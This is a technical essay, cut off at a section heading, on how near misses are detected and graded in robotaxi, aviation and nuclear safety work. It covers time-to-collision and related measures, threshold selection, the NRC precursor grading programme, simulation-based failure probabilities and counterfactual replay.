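
A margin that the specification makes compulsory can't be used to detect near misses, because entering it is already a failure. If a robotaxi must stay two metres from pedestrians, the near-miss margin has to be wider, perhaps three metres. The system would then log a pass at 2.4 metres, but it would also log every pass within three metres of somebody waiting safely at the kerb, which on a narrow street could include everyone waiting there.

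### Time to collision, required deceleration and post-encroachment time

Distance alone is a poor guide to danger, because a car two metres from a wall may be parked. Proximity measures take motion into account as well. The best known is time to collision (TTC), the time until two objects touch if both keep their present speed and direction:

TTC = Δs / Δv

Here Δs is the gap between the objects and Δv is the speed at which the gap is shrinking. If the gap is not shrinking, the time to collision is infinite.

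The deceleration rate needed to avoid a crash (DRAC) uses the same two quantities. A car that brakes steadily at rate a from a closing speed Δv covers a distance of Δv²/(2a) before it stops closing. Setting that distance equal to the gap gives:

DRAC = Δv² / (2Δs)

A car moving at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 15 m away will hit it in 1.5 seconds unless it slows down or steers away. To stop in time, it must brake at 10²/(2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s². *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) cites 1.6 to 5.5 m/s² as the typical range for emergency braking, so the car can stop if it brakes immediately. The paper also cites 1 to 1.3 seconds as the average time people take to respond to an obstacle by braking. A human driver who took one second would have 5 m left and would need to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars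 can manage even on a dry road.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the interval between the moment t₁ when one road user leaves the shared patch of road and the moment t₂ when the other enters it:

PET = t₂ − t₁

If a pedestrian clears the car's path 12.0 seconds into a recording and the car reaches the same spot at 13.4 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.4 seconds. Calculating it doesn't require predicting what either of them would have done next, but it can't be done until the event is over. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore separates measures that can trigger a warning during an event from those, such as post-encroachment time, that serve only for monitoring afterwards. The delay doesn't matter when software is searching a log. The measure still misses some events, because there is no post-encroachment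 time if the pedestrian jumps back before reaching the car's path.

Time to collision has a different weakness. Its usual form describes one vehicle following another along a straight line. Salah and her colleagues cite research in which one-dimensional values differed by roughly 20 percent from those that allowed for two-dimensional movement, even below 1.5 seconds, where accuracy matters most. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism and proposes measuring the evasive acceleration needed in two dimensions instead. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) objects more broadly to this whole family of scores, arguing that they depend mainly on assumptions about motion because nobody has calibrated them directly against actual collisions.

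### Near midair collisions

In aviation, the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines a near midair collision as an incident in which two aircraft could have collided because they came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The crew decides whether to report one, and the second criterion lets them report a hazard even if the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart.

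The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics also lists these reports by severity. Separation of less than 100 feet is critical. A less severe category covers incidents that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, which usually means the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart. Another covers encounters in which a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did.

Makers of collision-avoidance equipment use a narrower definition. According to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022), their performance standard defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An aeroplane that passes 300 feet directly above another is therefore close enough to meet the FAA's definition but not this one.

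The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) also relies on thresholds. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and alerts the crew if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both too small. It cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots follow its advice, according to an estimate cited in the paper. But its designers chose the rules for the traffic of the 1990s, and as traffic grew, it began to produce many nuisance alerts, especially around busy airports where pilots were keeping apart by sight. Engineers struggled to reduce these alerts because even a small change to the rules could affect the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict.

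### Choosing a threshold

If the threshold is too strict, the log misses some near misses, while a loose threshold records so many other encounters that near misses are hard to find. Around Reagan National Airport, investigators counted about 180 times as many close encounters with the wider of their two limits as with the narrower one. In January 2026, the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had no effective strategy for identifying and reducing the hazard, despite data showing repeated close encounters. Some helicopter operators had also wrongly assumed that the altitudes published for their route provided a safety margin from aeroplanes.

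If people have labelled a set of events as safe or dangerous, engineers can try many thresholds and record the share of dangerous events each one catches and the share of safe events it flags by mistake. They often choose the threshold that comes closest to catching every dangerous event with no false alarms. This method gives the two shares equal weight, which is misleading when near misses are rare.

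Suppose 100,000 encounters include 100 near misses. A loose threshold that catches 95 percent of the near misses and flags 5 percent of the safe encounters logs 95 near misses and 4,995 false alarms. A strict threshold that catches 70 percent and flags 0.1 percent of the safe encounters logs 70 near misses and about 100 false alarms. At ten minutes per entry, the loose log takes about 850 hours to review and the strict one about 28. Finding the 25 extra near misses therefore takes roughly 33 hours of work each. That may be worthwhile if one of them exposes a fault that could kill someone, but a team with 100 hours can't finish reviewing the loose log.

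False alarms do more harm in a cockpit than in a log, because they distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system. A log can therefore use a looser threshold than a live warning. The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, account for these harms explicitly by assigning a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the possible collisions to find the action with the best expected result in each state. When two aircraft are almost level with each other but still some way apart, the best action can be to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. Katz and her colleagues note that the penalties need careful tuning.

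Measurement error makes it uncertain whether a threshold has been crossed. If a robotaxi is 17 m from an obstacle and its best estimate of the closing speed is 10 m/s, the time to collision is 1.7 seconds, so a detector with a threshold of 1.5 seconds logs nothing. But if the belief state gives that speed a standard deviation of 1 m/s, there is about a 9 percent chance that the car was closing faster than 11.3 m/s and had less than 1.5 seconds. TCAS uses only the best estimate, while ACAS X uses a belief state. Errors also tend to cluster when accuracy matters most. Salah and her co-authors point out that tracking software is prone to lose road users or confuse one with another where they are negotiating who goes first.

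In *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, Jiao argues that no hard boundary separates conflicts from safe interactions, so a continuous measure is necessary. In practice, a team can set a loose threshold for recording, store the measured value with each entry, and review the entries from most to least extreme for as long as time allows.

### A toddler at 13 feet and a railway at 8

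On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* that the father saw a Waymo robotaxi pull away from a stop sign just as she stumbled. He rushed with her stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He thinks she "could have very easily been killed". Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. The father agrees that the car seemed to detect them and signaled that it was yielding, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

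Thirteen feet is about 4 m, twice the distance in the two-metre rule. The car had only just set off and was probably slow. If, to invent some figures, it was moving at 3 m/s when it was 7 m from the girl, it had 2.3 seconds to collision and could have stopped by braking gently, at 0.6 m/s². A threshold of 1.5 seconds would then leave the event out of the log. But the two accounts disagree about the order of events, and a minimum distance can't show which is right. A time-stamped record of the car's speed and the stroller's position could show whether the car stopped first. Even if it didn't, it might still have stopped without the father's help.

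The other dispute concerns which margin applies. A video from Austin shows a Waymo car without passengers stopped inside a railway crossing as a train goes by. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* reports that the company described a "controlled stop" more than 2.5 m (8.2 feet) before the tracks. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles tells drivers on its website to stop between 15 and 50 feet from the nearest rail.

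By Waymo's own figure, the car was at little more than half the minimum distance from the rail. But its time to collision was infinite, because the car was stationary and the train would stay on its rails. The car also satisfied a two-metre rule when measured from the rail, though the gap to the train itself was smaller because trains overhang their rails. The state's margin is presumably wide because a train can't swerve or stop quickly, so a car that rolls forward or is hit from behind has little room for error.

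With a single threshold of 10 feet, a detector would log the car at the railway but not the one near the toddler. At 15 feet, it would log both, along with a large share of the parked cars and waiting pedestrians that a robotaxi passes in a day.

### Why one threshold cannot fit every setting

Measuring in seconds removes only part of the problem. Dividing the closing speed by twice the time to collision gives the deceleration needed, so the same 1.5 seconds becomes more dangerous as speed rises:

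| Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 4.5 m | 1.5 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 1.5 s | 10 m/s² |

The car can stop comfortably at 3 m/s but will probably crash at 30 m/s. A threshold on deceleration would handle these cases better, but it still wouldn't account for whether the road is wet or the other road user is about to turn.

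How dangerous a given margin is also depends on what road users intend. Jiao and colleagues observe that three seconds to collision can be dangerous for vehicles moving fast on a highway, but not necessarily for a vehicle slowing down for a junction. A post-encroachment time of two seconds might mean a narrow escape for two cars at an intersection, but cyclists routinely cross each other's paths that closely.

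### Comparing a gap with normal gaps in the same context

Traffic researchers call an encounter a "conflict" when road users would risk colliding if they carried on as they were, and many reserve "near miss" for severe conflicts. Jiao and colleagues treat conflicts as extremes of ordinary driving, and judge a gap by how unusual it is in its context instead of by a fixed threshold.

The method first describes the context. For a lane change, this includes both vehicles' speeds and lengths, their relative velocity, the acceleration of the vehicle changing lanes, and the other vehicle's heading and direction from it. A statistical model then learns from recorded traffic how the gaps between vehicles vary in each context. It represents the gaps by a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, and gives similar contexts similar distributions.

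Let F(s) be the share of normal gaps in that context that are shorter than the observed gap s. The probability that n ordinary encounters would all have wider gaps than this one is:

C(n; s) = (1 − F(s))ⁿ

The intensity of the conflict is the largest n for which this probability is at least one half, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − F(s)).

Whether a 10 m gap between two vehicles is extreme depends on the traffic. Suppose the median gap on a motorway is 30 m and the logarithms of the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 1.4 percent of gaps are then shorter than 10 m, and the intensity is about 49. In slow traffic with a median gap of 8 m and the same spread, 67 percent of gaps are shorter than 10 m, and the intensity is below 1.

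Jiao and colleagues trained the model on lane changes that drones had filmed at six places on German highways. They tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded drivers in the United States in the early 2000s. They counted the first three seconds of each recording as safe and the three seconds before the closest approach as dangerous. They compared the model with time to collision, required deceleration and the proportion of stopping distance, which divides the gap by the distance the following car would need to stop at 5.5 m/s².

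| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-based intensity | 17 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Time to collision | 4.2 s | 93.9% | 0% |
| Required deceleration | 0.45 m/s² | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 0.52 | 57.6% | 25.8% |

An intensity of 17 corresponds to a gap shorter than about 96 percent of normal gaps. The much simpler time to collision measure did about as well as the new method, catching 62 of the 66 near-crashes to the new method's 63, with no false alarms. Most of these events involved one car following another, the situation time to collision was designed for. It is more impressive that a model trained on German lane changes worked on American near-crashes from more than 15 years earlier. All four sets of figures are somewhat optimistic because Jiao and colleagues chose each threshold using the same 66 events. Zero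 false alarms in 66 short stretches of driving is also compatible with a true rate of 4 percent, which would fill a large fleet's log with false alarms.

The methods' results differed far more when Jiao and colleagues applied them to 13,364 lane changes in the German recordings. Of the 750 conflicts found, 67 were identified by both methods, 18 by time to collision alone, and 665 by the context-based method alone. Time to collision finds a conflict only when the vehicles would collide if they kept their current directions, so it can easily miss one car squeezing in beside another. But nobody had labelled these lane changes, so it is unknown how many of the 665 a reviewer would call near misses.

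The context-based method missed three near-crashes, one of which shows a problem with using it on logs. A vehicle merged in front of another, whose driver braked to avoid a collision. Because braking was part of the context, the model compared the gap with gaps between vehicles that were already slowing down, and it estimated a low probability of conflict throughout. This is arguably correct for a live warning, since the driver was dealing with the danger, but a safety team looking for near misses wants to find the event because the driver had to brake.

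The method also does not estimate when a collision would happen or how severe it would be, and Jiao and colleagues did not test it on pedestrians or cyclists. Other researchers extrapolate crash rates from the closest encounters. They are making a stronger claim, which needs to be tested separately.

A later paper by Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, uses neural networks to learn the normal spacing in every direction around a road user. The context can include any measurable factor, such as the weather. Training again requires only ordinary driving data, with no labels for crashes or risk. This is a major practical advantage because a fleet records ordinary driving all day but very rarely records a crash.

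The drawback is that normal behaviour can be dangerous. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, a model trained there will classify a short gap as normal. A model trained only on traffic around Reagan National could have classified many of the close encounters between helicopters and airliners as normal spacing. A fixed margin based on how far an aircraft can stray from its altitude would not have depended on local habits.

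## Grading a near miss by the probability that it would have ended in failure

With the probability that each event would have ended in a collision, a safety team can compare a close pass, a sensor fault and a failed emergency brake on one scale, even though no measure of distance or time applies to all three. A safety margin can show that a robotaxi passed within 2.4 metres of a pedestrian, and a comparison with other traffic can show that such a gap is unusual, but neither gives the probability of a collision.

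### The remaining failure probability

The remaining failure probability, h(s), is the probability that a system now in state s will enter a failure state before it returns to safe operation:

h(s) = P(failure before safety | current state s)

Its value is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a safe one. In any other state, it is the average of its values in the states that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

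h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′)

The dynamics model supplies P(s′ | s), on the assumption that the system goes on choosing its actions as it normally does.

Computing h requires defining the safe states as well as the failures. For a robotaxi, a safe state might be one in which nobody is in the car's path or about to enter it. Without safe states to end it, the calculation would continue through later trips until the car hit something, and h would be close to 1 for every car.

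The state includes the car's own software. If a child is standing behind a parked van and the car has not detected her, it won't slow down, so h is higher than for a car in the same place that has detected her.

During a near miss, h rises and then falls. Once the pedestrian is back on the pavement it is close to 0 again, so the grade for the whole event has to be the highest value along the way. The software never knows the state exactly, so at each moment it averages h over its belief state:

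grade = the maximum over t of Σ bₜ(s) · h(s)

Here bₜ(s) is the probability that the belief state gives to state s at time t.

The average can hide an important difference in how certain robotaxis are of their situations. Suppose a robotaxi is about to pass the parked van. Its belief state assigns a 2 percent probability to a child being about to run out, where h is 0.9, and 98 percent to the space being empty, where h is 0. The grade is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Another robotaxi, following a cyclist on a wet road, is certain of its situation and has an h of 0.018, so it gets the same grade.

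The first car can't tell whether it is in extreme danger or none. It could find out by slowing down until its cameras can see behind the van, or by using a sensor mounted higher up. Better sensors would not help the second car, which can reduce its risk only by driving more slowly or leaving a larger gap. A log should therefore store a second number with the grade, such as the highest h among states with a probability of at least 1 percent. That number is 0.9 for the first car and 0.018 for the second.

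### Regrading when all the data are in

During an event, the belief state is based only on the observations made so far. Later observations often resolve the uncertainty. If the child walks out from behind the van two seconds after the robotaxi has passed, she was almost certainly there all along, and the grade rises from 0.018 to nearly 0.9. If the rear camera shows an empty space behind the van, the grade falls to 0. This recalculation, called smoothing, revises the probabilities of past states but does not change h. If h took into account that the car got past safely, every near miss would have a grade of 0.

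Regrading can mislead people who add up grades to estimate how many collisions to expect. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 such vans. A child is about to run out in 20 cases, and the cars hit 18 of the children and miss two. The original grades add up to 1,000 × 0.018 = 18, which is correct. The revised grades also add up to 18, since 20 events now have a grade of 0.9 and the rest have a grade of 0. But if the near-miss log leaves out the 18 collisions because they go to accident investigators, its revised grades add up to 1.8, a tenth of the true figure.

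### The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the longest-running programme for grading near misses in this way. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended in 1978 that analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to study precursors, and the NRC set up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its analysts have since identified more than 900 precursors in events going back to 1969.

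The failure they are concerned with is damage to the reactor core. If something has disturbed the plant, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of power from the grid, they calculate a conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the disturbance and the equipment failures that occurred)

This is h for a plant in that condition. If nothing has disturbed the plant but some equipment turns out to have been broken, they calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period when it was out of action:

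ΔCDP = P(core damage in that period | equipment broken) − P(core damage in that period | equipment normal)

This second measure grades latent conditions, such as a dead emergency brake that no car has yet needed.

Analysts work from a computer model of each plant. Its event trees set out what could follow a disturbance, and its fault trees set out how each safety system could fail. The NRC's handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), tells them to treat every failure that occurred as certain but to give equipment that worked its usual probability of failing, a rule known as the "failure memory approach". If analysts treated the successes as certain too, every near miss would have a grade of 0, because none of them ended in failure.

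Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure. A pump that delivers 500 gallons a minute instead of its rated 600 has not failed if 500 is enough to cool the reactor. But a pump that ran throughout its test with a slow oil leak counts as failed if the oil would have run out within the time the plant might need the pump, usually 24 hours in the model.

Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is normally a precursor if its grade is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. At 10⁻⁴ it is an important precursor, and at 10⁻³ a significant one. The lowest threshold for disturbances is higher at plants where a permanent loss of the normal means of feeding water to the steam system or condensing the steam has a grade above 10⁻⁶. At those plants, a disturbance must be graded at least as high as that loss to be a precursor.

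In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event's grade was 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July did count, with a grade of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Because the threshold varies by plant, a count of precursors across plants can include one event and leave out a more dangerous one.

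The most recent event on the NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors is from 2002. Coolant had leaked through cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and corroded the steel head of the reactor vessel. The analysts also included the possibility that debris would have clogged the sump that collects spilled coolant for reuse, and that the high-pressure pumps would have degraded while recirculating it. The plant would have needed both if the head had given way, so the combination was worse than any of the problems alone. They graded the event at 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, although no coolant pipe had broken and the core was undamaged.

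Recent grades are much lower. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that analysts screened 165 event reports from plants, examined 24 in detail and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, which a simple count would not show. The NRC published a newer edition, the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, in June 2026.

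### The method applied to a robotaxi

Suppose a robotaxi's main sensor develops a fault just as a pedestrian steps into its path. A backup sensor should take over, but fails with probability 0.1. If it does, the emergency brake should stop the car, but fails with probability 0.05. If that happens too, the pedestrian fails to get out of the way with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented, and for now each one is assumed to stay the same whatever caused the earlier failures. A collision requires all three barriers to fail, so immediately after the sensor fault:

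h = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015

To grade an event, an analyst replaces the probability of each failure that occurred with 1:

| What happened after the sensor fault | Backup | Brake | Pedestrian | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup took over | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| The backup failed and the brake stopped the car | 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| The backup and brake failed and the pedestrian jumped clear | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
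| The backup took over, but a mechanic later found that the brake had been dead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The first three grades are also the values h takes as the car loses one barrier after another. The last row shows why it is worth waiting for the mechanic, since nobody in the car would have noticed that event, yet it was twice as dangerous as the one that ended in an emergency stop.

The NRC gives a similar example, in which a reactor shuts down and everything works as designed. Twenty days later a cooling pump fails a routine test, and engineers work out that it would not have run during the shutdown either. Analysts then count the pump as failed when they grade the shutdown. In practice, they search at most a year of a plant's other reports for such overlaps, and they don't redo a finished analysis. If a later report reveals an overlap, they account for it when they analyse that report.

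The pedestrian's reflexes lower the grade in the same way the brake does. A team that doesn't want to count on luck can set the probability that the pedestrian fails to jump clear to 1. The emergency stop then has a grade of 0.05, and the event in which the pedestrian jumped clear has a grade of 1, the same as a collision.

### Barriers that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one barrier doesn't make the failure of the next more likely. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* warns that poor maintenance or a shared design can disable several pieces of equipment meant to back one another up, and that an analysis may understate the risk if it ignores this.

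The handbook gives the example of three emergency diesel generators, any one of which could power the plant. Each has a 2.7 percent chance of failing while it runs. The chance of losing all three, with a shared cause involved, is about 1 in 10,000. Once one generator has failed, the chance of losing the other two with a shared cause involved is 3.9 in 1,000, some 37 times higher, because the plant has one fewer generator and whatever made the first one fail may also have affected the others. Without shared causes, the chance of losing the other two would be about 0.7 in 1,000.

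The same thing could happen in the robotaxi. Suppose one in five of the backup sensor's failures comes from the loss of a power supply, which also disables the emergency brake, and that the brake otherwise fails with its usual probability of 0.05. Once the backup has failed, the brake's chance of failing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The grade for the emergency stop becomes 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, nearly five times the figure in the table.

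Plant owners often dispute this part of a grade. After a generator fails, they test the others, show that they work, and argue that the failure was isolated. The NRC does not lower the grade for this. It reasons that even after one failure, a shared cause is unlikely to have disabled the rest, so a successful test is to be expected. But a test that found a second broken generator would raise the grade, so a successful test should lower it at least slightly, and the rule probably makes grades somewhat too high. The rule makes more sense for judging how serious a lapse in maintenance was, since the owner could not have known in advance that the other generators would be unaffected.

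Another convention makes grades too low. The NRC's models account for shared causes of failure only within groups of similar, interchangeable components, because methods for handling shared causes across different systems are not yet good enough. A backup sensor and a brake are different systems, so an analyst who followed this convention for the robotaxi would leave out their shared power supply unless someone had explicitly added it to the model.

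### Simulating what could have happened next

Engineers can draw a tree of possible failures for a nuclear plant because it has a limited number of safety systems, and they have spent decades listing how those systems can fail. Too many things could happen next on a city street for anyone to draw them all this way. Engineers can instead load the logged state into a simulator, run it many times with different random events, and calculate the share of runs that end in failure. If the belief state is a set of sampled guesses, some of the runs can start from each guess.

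The random events have to occur about as often as they do in reality. The Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* calls them disturbances and says engineers can model their probabilities from expert knowledge or real-world data. For a robotaxi, they include sensor errors and the choices of other road users. In their review, Corso and colleagues distinguish three uses of such a model: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Grading a near miss requires the third, because a single simulated collision shows only that h is greater than 0.

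Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) define a quantity much like h in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. Their "threat function" is the probability that a car will end in a failure state if it takes a given action now and then follows a fixed driving policy. They estimate it by running a simulator, then use it to rewind collisions and try a safer driver, whereas grading only runs forward from the state the car was in. Even a policy of random driving was useful for their purpose, but it wouldn't work for grading, because a car that drives at random after a sensor fault is far more likely to crash than one that brakes.

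Simple counting works well when h is large. If h is 0.3, about 230 runs are enough to estimate it with a typical error of 10 percent. If h is 0.0015, the same precision takes about 67,000 runs, and 1,000 runs have a 22 percent chance of producing no collision at all. Simple counting becomes impractical for very safe systems. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) gives five years as the time needed to validate safety at the level expected of aeroplanes, with 16 simulations running in parallel.

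Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. Each run that ends in failure counts for the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of the events in that run and q(x) is their probability in the altered simulator:

h ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in failure

Suppose engineers raise the failure probability of all three of the robotaxi's barriers to 0.5. About 125 of every 1,000 runs then end in a collision. Each counts as 0.0015/0.125 = 0.012 of a collision, so the estimated collision probability is 125 × 0.012/1,000 = 0.0015, which is correct. The typical error with 1,000 runs falls from about 80 percent to about 8 percent.

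In a real simulator, nobody knows beforehand which events to make more common. The cross-entropy method starts with a guess, then raises the probability of the events seen in the runs that came closest to failure. A related technique, splitting, saves the runs that have lost one barrier and restarts many copies from that point. Each stage then needs to produce only a moderately rare event. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a statistical model that predicts which inputs will cause failures, and use it to choose what to simulate next. All of these methods can concentrate on the first kind of failure they find and miss another. The estimate of h is then likely to be too low, though it can look precise because of the failures that were found.

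The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these techniques along with methods for monitoring a system while it runs. A talk at JuliaCon 2025, a programming conference, applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course. The controller that should keep them apart can fail after a series of observation errors that ordinary simulation would rarely produce.

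### Working backwards from a collision

For some problems, a computer can calculate h for every state in advance. It starts with the failure states, where h is 1, and works back one step at a time with the averaging formula. ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses this kind of calculation.

Suppose two aircraft are about to pass each other and will collide only if they are level at that moment. At each step, the vertical gap between them has a 50 percent chance of staying the same, a 25 percent chance of shifting 100 feet one way and a 25 percent chance of shifting 100 feet the other way. The values of h are then:

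| Vertical gap | When passing | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 100 feet | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 feet | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

For example, suppose two aircraft have a vertical gap of 100 feet two steps before passing. In the next step, they can become level with probability 0.25, keep the same gap with probability 0.5, or move apart with probability 0.25. The probability of failure, h, is then 0.5, 0.25 or 0, respectively, so h two steps before passing is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25. A gap of 200 feet carries no risk one step before passing but some risk two steps before, a difference that a fixed margin of 200 feet would miss.

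Engineers run the ACAS X calculation on the ground and store the results in lookup tables. In flight, the system looks up the entries for the states the aircraft might be in and averages them over its belief state, much as the formula for a grade does. The entries also include penalties for advisories, so they are not pure collision probabilities. If the engineers removed those penalties and counted a collision as 1, the tables would contain the lowest collision probability that any series of advisories could achieve. To grade a real encounter, they would have to repeat the calculation with the advisories the system would give and the way pilots actually respond.

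Tables are practical for two aircraft because a few numbers describe the encounter. With five numbers and 20 possible values for each, a table has 3.2 million entries. Describing ten road users around a robotaxi, each by a position and a velocity in two dimensions, would take 40 numbers, so the table would need about 10⁵² entries. Simulation avoids this problem because it covers only states that the car could reach from the logged state.

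### Checking grades against accidents

Grades are well calibrated if about one in ten events graded near 0.1 ends in failure, and likewise at other levels. The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check. The grades of the 49 events listed from 1973 to 2002 add up to about 1.02, so if they were well calibrated, we would expect about one accident with core damage. There was one, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list because it was an actual accident.

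The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single accident would still not be surprising if the true expected number were three times higher or lower. Two events also supply about 70 percent of the total, so the sum depends mainly on whether analysts graded those two correctly. One, graded 0.3, was an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. The other, graded 0.4, was a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

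In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, as a similar valve did 18 months later in the accident at Three Mile Island. Despite the close resemblance, the Davis-Besse event has one of the lowest grades on the list, 0.001, which is a three-hundredth of Rancho Seco's. The grade may still be correct, since events that are unlikely to end badly sometimes do. But the operators at Three Mile Island misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the probability of such a mistake is much harder to estimate than the probability that a pump will fail to start.

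Nobody will be able to check the recent grades in this way. Nine of the ten precursors from 2024 have grades below 10⁻⁵, and those nine grades add up to less than 1 in 10,000. At that yearly rate, such events would lead to fewer than one accident every 10,000 years on average.

A robotaxi fleet has more data, because it drives far more often and its failures are less rare. Its engineers can also check each probability separately. If the fleet has needed its emergency brakes 400 times and they have failed 20 times, 0.05 is a reasonable estimate of their failure probability. The engineers should also check how often the brakes fail when the backup has just failed, because a shared cause would raise that rate.

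### Failure modes missing from the model

A failure mode that nobody has put into the model contributes nothing to h. More simulation doesn't help, because a simulator never produces an event that has a probability of 0 in its model. The relative error is largest for low grades. Suppose the robotaxi has an unknown software fault that would cause a collision in 1 percent of these situations, regardless of the barriers. The grade of 0.3 should then be about 0.307, a negligible difference. But the grade of 0.0015 should be about 0.0115, nearly eight times as high, and a team that reviews the highest-graded events first might never reach that one.

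The NRC's models had large gaps for decades. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to all of them until December 2017, and it added high winds by 2020. In July 2024 most of the models still did not cover fires inside the plant, floods inside the plant or both, even though the Browns Ferry fire has the highest grade on the list of significant precursors. If a pump breaks at a plant whose model does not cover fires, the calculated grade leaves out the risk from fires in which the plant would have needed that pump. Analysts have to estimate that risk from other studies, and often they can say only whether it is likely to push the event over the threshold.

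Two features of the programme help to find such gaps. The people who screen event reports can select any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, even if it meets none of the other criteria. Analysts also compare each event they analyse in detail with the model, and change the model if it can't represent the event.

Both depend on people recognising that something is missing, which is harder for software that grades its own log. An event tree that ends when a robotaxi stops after a collision gives no probability to further injury. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, stopped with a pedestrian underneath it and then began to pull over.

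## Finding near misses that no margin records by replaying events with changes

A robotaxi that must stay 2 m from pedestrians passes one at 2.1 m. The pedestrian had just jumped 1.5 m sideways to avoid it. Without the jump, the gap would have been 0.6 m. The pass broke no rule, and widening the margin enough to record it would also record many harmless passes. Software has to replay the event without the jump to tell this pass apart from the harmless ones.

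Dietterich defines such near misses by comparing the utilities, U, of two end states. Start from the state sₜ at the end of the event and go back k steps. Change the state or the system's action at that point, then run the model forward to time t again, which leads to a different end state s′ₜ. The event was a near miss if the new ending is far worse than the real one:

U(s′ₜ) ≪ U(sₜ)

Only the car's behaviour counts as an action here, so a replay can change the pedestrian's jump only by changing the state. For example, software could change the state one second before the pass so that the pedestrian is looking at a phone and doesn't notice the car. Suppose a legal pass has a utility of 0, a breach of the two-metre rule −10 and a collision −1,000. The replay then ends at −10 instead of 0. Whoever sets the scale has to decide whether that is "far" worse, but if a breach counts as a failure,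 this was a counterfactual near miss, an event that would have ended in failure had some earlier state or action been slightly different.

Event-tree grading starts from a state the system reached and treats what follows as random. A replay changes part of the logged event and keeps the rest as recorded, except where the change affects it.

Dietterich calls existing detection methods "highly local" because they look for sensor readings outside their usual range and for violations of a minimum separation. In his 2025 talk, he still listed methods for counterfactual near misses among the things AI needs.

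### Why past events alone cannot give the answer

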